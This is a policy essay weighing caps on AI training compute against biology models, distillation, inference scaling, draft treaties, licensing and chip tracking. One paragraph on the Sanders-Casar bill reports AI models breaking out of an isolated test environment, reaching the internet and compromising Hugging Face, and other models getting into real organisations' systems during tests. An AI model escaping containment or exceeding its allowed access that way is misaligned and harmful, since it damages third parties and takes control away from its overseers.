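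Their principle was that cruder metrics should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. By that standard a compute cap is a mistake, because it attaches a prohibition, the most final requirement, to a metric that its defenders call crude. They also thought that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does the opposite, banning training runs at a tenth of the size at which the EU requires only notification and testing.

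So people who cite the 2024 case for compute thresholds in support of a cap are using an argument that was made only for a different purpose. Supporters of a cap can reply with Scher and colleagues' objection that testing a finished model may come too late. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as regulators could lift them once they proved unnecessary. A short pause might just meet that condition, but a ban lasting decades would not.

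Events since 2024 have supported both sides a little. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, and companies began putting much more effort into post-training and longer reasoning. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers attributed this to weaker training methods.

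The leading companies still pay for very large training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if size had stopped mattering. By 2026, outside estimates put the training compute for Anthropic's Mythos above that of any run in Epoch's records. But a smaller run is now weaker evidence that a model is less capable.

### Real models against three caps

The table below compares twelve models with three possible caps on training compute. Scher and colleagues propose 10^24 FLOP, the EU's reporting threshold is 10^25, and Anthony Aguirre proposes 10^27. "Stopped" means that a new run of the same size would be illegal, though the existing model could remain in use.

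| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Forecasts weather | 2 × 10^22 at most | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts molecular structures | Probably 10^23 or less | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Models proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | About 10^24 | Borderline | Allowed | Allowed |
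| Evo 2 | Models genomes | About 2 × 10^24 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose, open weights | About 4 × 10^24 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B | General-purpose, open weights | About 5 × 10^24 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Movie Gen | Generates video | Just under 10^25 | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Inflection-2 | General-purpose, from 2023 | About 10^25 | Stopped | Borderline | Allowed |
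| GPT-4 | General-purpose, from 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose, from 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |
| Mythos 5 | General-purpose, from 2026 | 1 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Stopped | Stopped | Borderline |

These figures vary greatly in reliability. Inflection announced its own number for Inflection-2, while Epoch estimated the one for GPT-4 from reports about the chips and how long they ran. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, gives a margin of error for each kind of estimate. A "confident" figure should be right to within a factor of three, a "likely" one to within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31, so a speculative 10^26 could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Inspectors with access to a developer's records would have far more accurate figures,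 but outsiders often cannot tell which side of a cap a leading model is on.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos would have been legal under Aguirre's cap. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is "probably Mythos 5". A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, shows how one could reach that figure. It assumes the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second in a low-precision format, running for three months at 40% of their peak. This is an estimate of what a company's chips could have done in that time, not a record of the actual run. If the run was a little shorter or the chips a little less busy, Mythos would have been under the cap.

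The compute figures for two of the smaller models, GraphCast and AlphaFold 3, are also estimates. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At their peak speed of about 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, the chips could have done at most about 2 × 10^22 operations. The AlphaFold 3 figure is inferred from a comparison by Epoch AI, which found that the largest protein language models, such as ESM3, used about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised models in AlphaFold's class.

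Driving systems are missing because their developers publish very little about how they train them. The draft treaty's exception for self-driving cars suggests that its limits could otherwise apply to such systems.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped no model trained before 2026, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. It would block only larger successors to today's best models. A cap of 10^25 would have stopped large general-purpose models and a few video generators. A cap of 10^24 would also have stopped some scientific models and many chatbots that anyone can already download and run.

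### Useful models above the line

Most narrow models would fall below all of these caps. A university group running 100 H100 chips at 40% of their peak would need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Few had compute figures, and those ranged from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is about a hundredth of the compute developers use to train leading language models.

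A higher cap would stop almost no narrow models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found 33, of which 30 were general-purpose language models and three were video generators. It also looked for biology, audio and game-playing models of that size and found none.

The strictest cap would do more harm. The clearest case is Evo 2, a language model for DNA that the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, built with Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the training set contained 8.85 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, from more than 128,000 genomes, and the largest version has 40 billion parameters. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which here are nucleotides. That gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (8.85 × 10^12), or about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about twice the draft treaty's limit, so the Arc Institute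 would have needed an exception or a smaller model.

The compute used to train ESM3 was almost exactly at the cap. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained it on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins, so that a biologist could describe a protein and have the model propose one. Some of the proteins it proposed worked and were very unlike any known from nature. ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and, according to Nvidia, took about 25 times as much compute as the previous version, ESM2. The legality of repeating the run could depend on how compute is counted, since the two standard methods can differ by a factor of two.

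How much science would lose under a 10^24 cap depends on whether the next useful biology models need much larger runs. Epoch's researchers think data limits biology models more than compute does. Others in the field disagree. Latent Space's *ESMFold2*, notes to an interview with Alex Rives, who led work on the ESM models, describes protein models as improving predictably with compute, much as language models do.

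The record so far is closer to Epoch's view. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest protein and genome language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, though the true rate could be from 2 to 6. At 3.7-fold a year, the 10^24 FLOP reached in mid-2024 would have grown to 10^25 by about spring 2026. Epoch's 2026 survey reports no model of that size. But drug companies may keep their largest models private, and growth could resume. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent further growth, at least among openly trained models.

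The other harmless models above the line on Epoch's list of 33 include chatbots that few people would miss today, such as Inflection-2 and Aramco's Metabrain. The companies that made them were never near the front of the field for long. Inflection-2 used about two and a half times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which is a far better model. A cap slightly below 10^25 would have stopped Inflection-2 and allowed DeepSeek-R1, so compute can rank models badly when they are built even fourteen months apart.

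More models would cross any fixed compute threshold each year as spending on AI grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. The first above 10^26, Grok 3, was released in February 2025, and the median forecast was about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Neither forecast accounts for a cap, so the later figures roughly indicate how many models a cap would prevent. Most of these would be well behind the best models of their time, so a typical one would pose little danger and perhaps offer little benefit beyond what existing models provide.

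### Small biology models

A biology model can be far below any proposed cap and still be worrying. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes two ways AI could contribute to a biological attack. A chatbot could teach a novice what only experts used to know, or a specialised tool could help an expert make something worse than anything that exists. Rules aimed at chatbots with very large training runs may do little about the specialised tools.

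Epoch's survey suggests that compute predicts a biology model's potential for misuse even less well than it predicts the model's usefulness. The content of the training data seems to matter more. The developers of Evo 2 and of the public version of ESM3 left certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, and both models did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses as a result. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone working with a dangerous virus, but a compute cap would treat them alike.

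Leaving sequences out of the training data is only a partial safeguard when the developer publishes the model's parameters, because someone else can train the model further on those sequences with little compute. About a fifth of the biology models in Epoch's survey were modified versions of existing models, including 58 based on ESM2.

Most small models have no safeguards. Epoch found some kind of safeguard in 95% of leading language models and in 1.4% of the other biology models. Much of the difference is probably reasonable, since a tool that predicts how well a drug dissolves hardly needs one. But the developers of the models a cap would leave alone also do the least to prevent misuse.

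The danger from these tools is uncertain. Researchers have published few direct tests of what the specialised models would let an attacker do, and an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill. Some unguarded protein models might be dangerous ones that a cap misses, but it would be wrong to count them all as dangerous, and the amount of compute used to train them doesn't help identify which are.

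The United States once tried to address this through a separate, lower threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order required reports on general models above 10^26 FLOP and on models trained mainly on biological sequences above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model, used six times the lower threshold. The reporting rule placed little burden on developers. But a cap at 10^23 FLOP would have stopped xTrimoPGLM, ESM3 and Evo 2, three of the largest scientific models in the field, while a much smaller model trained on dangerous viruses would have remained legal.

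A cap on large training runs does target the large general-purpose models that pose biological risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, combines several tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving into one score. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows leading models' scores rising clearly over successive generations. A few newer models score lower than older ones from the same company, but only because their developers trained them to refuse dangerous questions. Each new generation also had better data and methods, so the trend does not show how much of the rise came from compute.

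### Getting more from a small model

Developers can make a model more capable in several ways without a larger pre-training run, and they could use all of them on a model just below the cap.

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model learns from solutions the large one has already found, so it needs much less practice of its own. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its estimate for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 implies roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the small model, which is under even the strictest cap.

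GPT-4o was still better for most other purposes, and it answered without the long written reasoning that the small model had learned from DeepSeek. But the small model's poor general knowledge would do little to reassure a government worried about one dangerous skill.

Distillation needs a larger model to copy from. If a worldwide cap prevented new large models, a small one could learn only from those that already existed or from secret ones, so distillation would mainly spread existing abilities to more people. That is a serious problem if the fear is misuse, but less so if it is a system more capable than any yet built. Aguirre's rule of also counting the compute used to train the larger model would help only if inspectors could trace the source of the small model's training data.

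Post-training can have similar effects. Heim and Koessler report estimates that it can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would. At that time, it usually took around 1% of the compute used in the original run, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They saw its small share of total compute, and how often developers repeated it, as reasons to leave it out of the count. That is sensible for a reporting threshold, but under a cap it would let a developer stop pre-training at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then gain as much from post-training as if it had continued to between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

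Post-training also improves models above the cap, so it does not erase the advantage of size. But it can make two models with the same pre-training compute differ in ability as much as two models whose compute differs tenfold, which is the gap between a cap of 10^24 and one of 10^25. Scher and colleagues avoid most of this problem by separately limiting further training of existing models.

Inference is the hardest route for a training cap to cover. A user can let a reasoning model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Repeated attempts are very useful when success is easy to recognise, such as when a computer program runs correctly, but much less useful when someone would have to test every answer in a laboratory.

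*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling could break the whole strategy of governing AI by training compute. It reproduces results from ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, showing that scores kept rising as inference compute grew by a factor of 10,000. But an older model like GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because it soon stops improving, and researchers have to work to extend the range over which more compute helps.

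A training cap would not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^14. An answer that uses ten thousand times as much compute takes 1.4 × 10^18, and a user could request about 700,000 of these before the total reached 10^24. Counting inference toward the legal limit would not be a simple fix, because the same model would then be legal for a person who asks short questions and illegal for one who asks long ones.

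### What a cap sorts by

The table below shows how a cap of 10^24 FLOP would affect the models discussed here. Placing them in the table takes the kind of judgement that a cap is supposed to make unnecessary, and experts would place some of them differently.

| | Above 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Could be dangerous** | Leading general-purpose models, such as Grok 4 and Mythos 5 | Biology models trained on dangerous viruses; small general-purpose models with skills copied from larger ones |
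| **Probably harmless** | Inflection-2, Movie Gen, and Evo 2 as released | GraphCast, AlphaFold 3 and most protein models |

Raising the cap to 10^27 would allow every model in the lower left, as well as Grok 4 and possibly Mythos 5. None of the three caps would stop the models in the upper right, and a cap low enough to stop them would also stop a large part of computational biology.

Both rows contain large and small models, but the columns differ in how general the models are. Nearly all models above 10^25 FLOP are general-purpose, and nearly all narrow ones are below 10^24. This is because a model that must write, program and reason about any subject can learn from most of the text ever published, while a weather model has only a few decades of good records, so extra compute stops helping it sooner. A cap therefore spares most narrow models without anyone having to ask what they are for,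 which helps the cap's supporters, but only as long as narrow models stay small.

A cap also separates developers by how much they can spend. In 2024, Heim and Koessler assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they considered optimistic. At that price, a 10^24 FLOP run at 40% of peak speed would cost about $1.25 million, and a 10^27 run about $1.25 billion. The strictest cap would therefore restrict start-ups and large academic collaborations, while Aguirre's would restrict only companies and governments with more than a billion dollars to spend on one model.

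How much these errors matter depends on which danger people fear. A cap should seem fairly well aimed to someone who fears that a very capable general system will escape human control, because every system near that level has so far come from a very large training run or learned from a model that did. The small biology tools that a cap misses are not part of that fear. For someone who mainly fears terrorists or hostile states, a cap stops too many harmless chatbots and misses tools that deserve a closer look. That person would also want rules for small models. How dangerous those models are depends largely on which viruses they have learned about, so an official would have to examine what each one was trained to do.

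## Do the written proposals avoid judging individual projects?

Few of the written proposals rely on a compute limit alone. The strictest draft treaty bans large training runs whatever their purpose, but it lets officials make exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars, and many smaller runs would each need official approval. The main bill in the US Congress combines a compute limit with a ban on certain dangerous abilities, which somebody would have to recognise in a model.

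### The bands beneath the caps

Four published proposals set a cap, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists their limits side by side. Three are the proposals by Scher, Al Ramiah and Aguirre, and the fourth is *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The figures below are in FLOP.

| Proposal | Forbids new training above | Requires permission above | Rule for further training of existing models |
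|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Forbidden above 10^23 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence needed if the change makes the model more capable |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | None listed |

Three of the four proposals require developers to get permission for training runs in a band below the cap, and each band covers a hundredfold range of training compute. The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues has no such band, but it includes chips that need a valid licence to run and identity checks on computing companies' customers.

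Under Aguirre's and Miotti's plans, the licensing band would have mattered far more than the cap. The cap would have stopped no known model before 2026, but an official would have decided whether to license GPT-4 and Grok 4.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires approval for a much lower band of training runs, which includes a lot of ordinary research. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is below the treaty's cap of 10^24, but its developers would have needed approval to train it. Epoch AI estimates that at least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 were above 10^24. That leaves more than 200 models in the upper half of the band, at least twice as many as the cap would have stopped, so officials would spend most of their time on runs that the treaty allows.

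### A hospital's model under the draft treaty

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model to help doctors diagnose rare diseases. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of medical records, journal articles and general text would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about three months. The run would use three times the compute allowed by the treaty's cap, and as much as DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025.

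Some medical models might not count as AI under the treaty. Article II defines AI as any computer system that performs tasks requiring things like planning or learning. The drafters admit that this may be too broad, and say a better definition would leave out obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. A model that only detected tumours in scans could arguably be exempt on that ground, but not the hospitals' model, which would read a patient's notes and discuss the diagnosis.

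Since the run is above the cap, the hospitals need an exception. Article IV lets the agreement's technical body grant one for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can dismiss them early. The council's first two members are the United States and China, and either can veto any decision the technical body makes. A Brazilian hospital group could therefore convince the Director-General that its model was safe and still be denied an exception if either country vetoed it.

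The test in Article IV is safety, so nobody would have to estimate how many patients the model would help. But the drafters chose their examples with benefits in mind, and elsewhere they describe the exceptions as safe, specialised uses of AI that benefit society. In effect, they have judged the benefits of a few broad categories in advance and left an official to judge the safety of each activity. Article IV does not define "safe", set a deadline for the official's decision or require the official to explain a refusal.

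The hospitals would have to hand over the same evidence as anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP: all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body's staff would examine the data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what, because the drafters expect some of it to include health records and trade secrets. The body could ask for more documents, and could refuse the run if it did not get enough access to the data. None of the required material concerns the model's intended use, so officials would have to take the hospitals' word for who would use the model and for what.

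Even with an exception, the hospitals would probably also need written approval from two inspectors, one American and one Chinese. This approval is required for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Both inspectors must be physically present at the data centre, and either can refuse or insist on changes. Their only stated task is to verify that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, which is a fairly factual check, but Article IV does not limit refusals to that ground. Once training had begun, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

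The approved list makes every new training method suspect, whoever invented it. Because the treaty restricts research into better methods, an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code suggests forbidden research. This part of the treaty does ignore purpose, but it could still hurt the hospitals. If their engineers found a better way to combine scans with written notes, they could not use it until the technical body added it to the list, and either the United States or China could veto the addition. Someone would also have to decide how different a technique must be to count as new, since engineers change small details in nearly every large run.

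The hospitals could avoid most of this by training with less compute. Training a model with 28 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens would take just under 10^24 FLOP, so it would need the inspectors' approval but no exception. Alternatively, they could train an existing 70-billion-parameter model further on nearly 24 billion tokens of medical text before reaching 10^22 FLOP, and below that level they would not need anyone's approval. That might be enough for many medical uses, so the cap may restrict medicine less than it first appears.

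A good purpose can help a developer who asks for permission first. But if the hospitals went ahead with the full model without permission, their reasons would not matter, because under the treaty they would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

In 2023, Yudkowsky was willing to drop an exception for biology models if it complicated the ban. Less than three years later, Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute he co-founded, included several exceptions in their own proposed ban despite the complications.

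### Decisions that the number does not settle

The draft treaty leaves at least four kinds of decision to people. A model's purpose officially matters in only one of them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they have to judge | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the cap | Negotiators at first, then the technical body and the Executive Council | How dangerous models of a given size are as a class | No |
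| What counts as one training run | The technical body, subject to veto | Whether separate stages of training belong together | No |
| Whether to approve a run below the cap | American and Chinese inspectors | The code, the data and the methods | Not officially |
| Whether to grant an exception | The technical body, subject to veto | Whether the activity is safe | Yes |

Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study. Under their treaty, the Director-General could also change a compute limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A three-month run could therefore start within the limits and exceed them a month later because they had been lowered. A new limit would apply to everyone, but officials would know about every declared run above 10^22 FLOP, so they would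 know whose projects it would stop.

The definition of training is more careful than in most proposals, covering any process that changes a model's parameters by learning, including fine-tuning and trial-and-error learning. Developers cannot lower their compute total by using less precise arithmetic, because an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers.

However, Article II does not say when several runs on the same model count as one. A developer could train a model almost up to the cap and then carry out ten post-training runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each, roughly doubling the total. Each run would be legal on its own. The inspectors could stop this, because each post-training run would need their approval, but they would first have to notice the pattern and decide that it amounted to a single large run. The treaty therefore depends on case-by-case approval to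 enforce its cap, although the appeal of a numerical cap was that it would make such approval unnecessary.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The Sanders-Casar bill differs from the treaty in two main ways. Its compute limit is ten times as high and is meant to be temporary. It also permanently bans some systems based on what they can do. The sponsors want to stop companies from building machines that people cannot control and to pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules, according to their press release, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in the Orlando Advocate.

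Recent accidents are a large part of their case. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes several. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company. These accidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model while testing it, but much weaker evidence about where a compute limit should be.

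The House version of the bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both whole-number and floating-point operations count, so developers could not avoid the limit by changing the type of arithmetic. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not already released.

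This pause would affect the hospitals quite differently than the treaty would. The table compares two of the plans already described with a third, in which the hospitals download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tune it on 4 billion tokens of medical text. Meta trained that model with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| The hospitals' plan | Draft treaty | Pause in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed |
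| Train a new model with just under 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if both inspectors approve | Allowed |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B | Allowed without approval | Forbidden |

The fine-tuning would take about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the compute for the large new model, yet it is the only one of the three plans that the pause would stop. The pause applies to any model that was expensive to train, while the treaty limits the amount of new training. The bill's approach has some logic, since a little fine-tuning can give a large model a dangerous skill or remove its safeguards. But it would also stop hospitals from adapting models they already have. The sponsors' summary lists no exception for medicine, so hospitals would have nobody to ask for permission. In that respect the pause comes closer to a purpose-blind rule than the treaty does.

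After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reports. Officials would then start reviewing models one at a time, under rules that nobody has written yet. The Trump administration has already rejected that approach in an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard.

### The "precursor" traits

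The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the sponsors redefined while preparing the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September included any system that could match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, their press release described a system that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The best models of 2026 arguably met the first definition, but it is much harder to argue that they met the second.

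The ban also covers systems that are not superintelligent. Del Schlangen writes in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill lists six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The first is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

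Schlangen mainly objects that models already in use have these traits. The sponsors say in their press release that AI models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the leading companies would possess illegal systems on the day the law took effect, and so might anyone who had downloaded a sufficiently capable model.

A press release would not be enough evidence for a court to find that a particular model had a banned trait. The sponsors may also intend something like a ban on today's leading models. They want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect to find some in existing models. If they don't intend such a ban, the wording is too broad. If they do, this part of the bill matters far more than the pause, which mostly covers new systems.

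The first trait would be difficult to apply in any case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Reason points out that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, while "automate" is unqualified. Even if everyone agreed about the doubling, it describes a whole company's progress, so a regulator would still have to work out which of the company's models had the forbidden capacity.

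Schlangen also complains that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That is true of any preventive rule, including a compute cap.

Models with these traits would be banned at any size, so the hospitals' 3 × 10^24 FLOP model could be outside the pause and still be illegal. Casar says in the Orlando Advocate that the bill would halt AI with the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. A model that can recognise a rare poisoning contains some of the relevant information about toxins. The hospitals' intentions would not settle whether the model is legal, so officials would not need to judge them. They would still need to have the model tested and make the hard judgement of how much help with a weapon amounts to a capacity to develop one.

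The vagueness matters more because the penalties are severe. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A developer can calculate its compute in advance, but it cannot predict as reliably whether a jury will decide its model "greatly" accelerates research. Because recklessness is enough, a company that suspected a problem and carried on could be guilty without meaning to build anything dangerous.

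In November Casar proposed a narrower bill that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He called it a priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A separate law would need a definition, because nearly every leading laboratory now uses AI in its research and lawmakers would have to say how much of that use to allow.

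### Who has to prove what

Officials who judge exceptions to a ban have an easier job than officials who judge every project, mainly because a project they are unsure about stays banned until the developer resolves their doubts. If training were legal unless an official objected, that project would go ahead. It is sensible to put the burden on the developer, who knows much more about the project than the official does.

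The draft treaty puts the burden on the developer at every stage, but small changes to the text would shift it. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a different version of Article IV with the same compute limits. In that version, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP counts as approved if the inspecting agency does not reply to a request within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, though governments can appeal against excessive delays. There is no approved list of techniques, and no American or Chinese inspector has to sign off. A small laboratory would prefer this version because an overworked or uninterested agency could not block its project by doing nothing.

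The hospitals might find it harder to get an exception for a run above the cap. The website's version requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, so they would need support from governments. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can grant an exception unless a council member vetoes it. A two-thirds vote would require both members of a council of two but only six members of a council of nine, so no single country in the larger council could block a hospital's model to protect its own companies.

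The burden of proof would vary across the Sanders-Casar bill. During the pause, a developer would have no chance to prove that its advanced model was safe. Afterward, it would presumably have to satisfy the department before deployment. But in a criminal trial over a precursor trait, the government would have to prove that the model had the trait and that the defendant had been reckless. Prosecutors could prove this much more easily for a compute limit than for a capacity to accelerate research, because they could use records of the chips and how long they ran.

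Requiring developers to prove safety makes the official's job easier only if some of them can do it. If general-purpose models are as unpredictable as supporters of a cap argue, the hospitals cannot prove in advance that theirs will be safe. An honest official would have to refuse nearly every general-purpose model, and any approvals would probably reflect an official's optimism or a government's influence. The requirement is reasonable for narrow models, since a team that trains a model only on heart scans can show an inspector the scans.

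A more cautious official lets through fewer dangerous runs but stops more harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that one proposed run in a thousand is dangerous. An office that has to justify each refusal stops 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the harmless ones, while an office that refuses whenever it is unsure stops 99% of the dangerous runs and 80% of the harmless ones. The cautious office does better if a dangerous run does more than about 7,800 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. If the ratio is above about 20,000, a ban with no exceptions is better than either.

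On these numbers, a ban with exceptions is the best choice only when the ratio is between 7,800 and 20,000. Anyone who believes that one mistake could end humanity will put the ratio far higher and should want no exceptions. Scher and colleagues do believe this, so to defend their exceptions they need to show that the chance of an exempted project being dangerous is far below one in a thousand. That seems right for a model trained only on scans, but it is much less convincing for a language model as large as DeepSeek-V3 that belongs to a group of hospitals.

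Article IV seems to allow the technical body to build this distinction into the exception by exempting only models trained on certain kinds of medical data. But the article's example, "medical technology", describes a use, and a language model that answers doctors' questions fits it as well as a model that reads scans.

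## Can countries check a cap without knowing what each model is for?

An inspector enforcing a cap on training compute needs to know how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they spent training. The inspector does not have to decide whether a hospital's language model counts as medical technology. A very large training run is also harder to hide than a change in the developer's intentions, because it takes thousands of expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. Governments could therefore count each other's chips even if they did not believe each other's promises, which is the strongest practical argument for a rule that ignores purpose.

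Scher and Thiergart call the basic method compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check it. The owner then shows that too few unaccounted-for chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

A lower cap is harder to check. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. To rule out a single run of that size, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of those hours. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 280 million chip-hours, more than the whole centre has in three years. Inspectors enforcing that cap would not need to know what the centre was computing, as long as they knew how many chips it had and that it was not working jointly with other centres.

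### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Nearly all AI chips come from a few factories, so governments have a better chance of following the chips from there.

That does not help with the chips companies have already bought. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, expects them to find the vast majority. In an interview in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he points out that a business that buys $10 million of computers will report them to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction.

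Tax records help less with smuggled chips. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but they include no check on where the chips end up. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for stopping chip trafficking, Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators pieced together such cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

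At 2025 prices, $1 billion would have bought about 32,000 H100s. A developer with all of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours but would need about a year to reach 10^27. A count that missed that many chips would be useless for enforcing the strictest cap, 10^24, but might be good enough for the loosest, 10^27. Counting chips would probably be easier under a treaty than the smuggling record suggests, since China has no reason to help enforce American export controls. If the Chinese government had joined an agreement and wanted it to last, its own police would be looking for unregistered chips.

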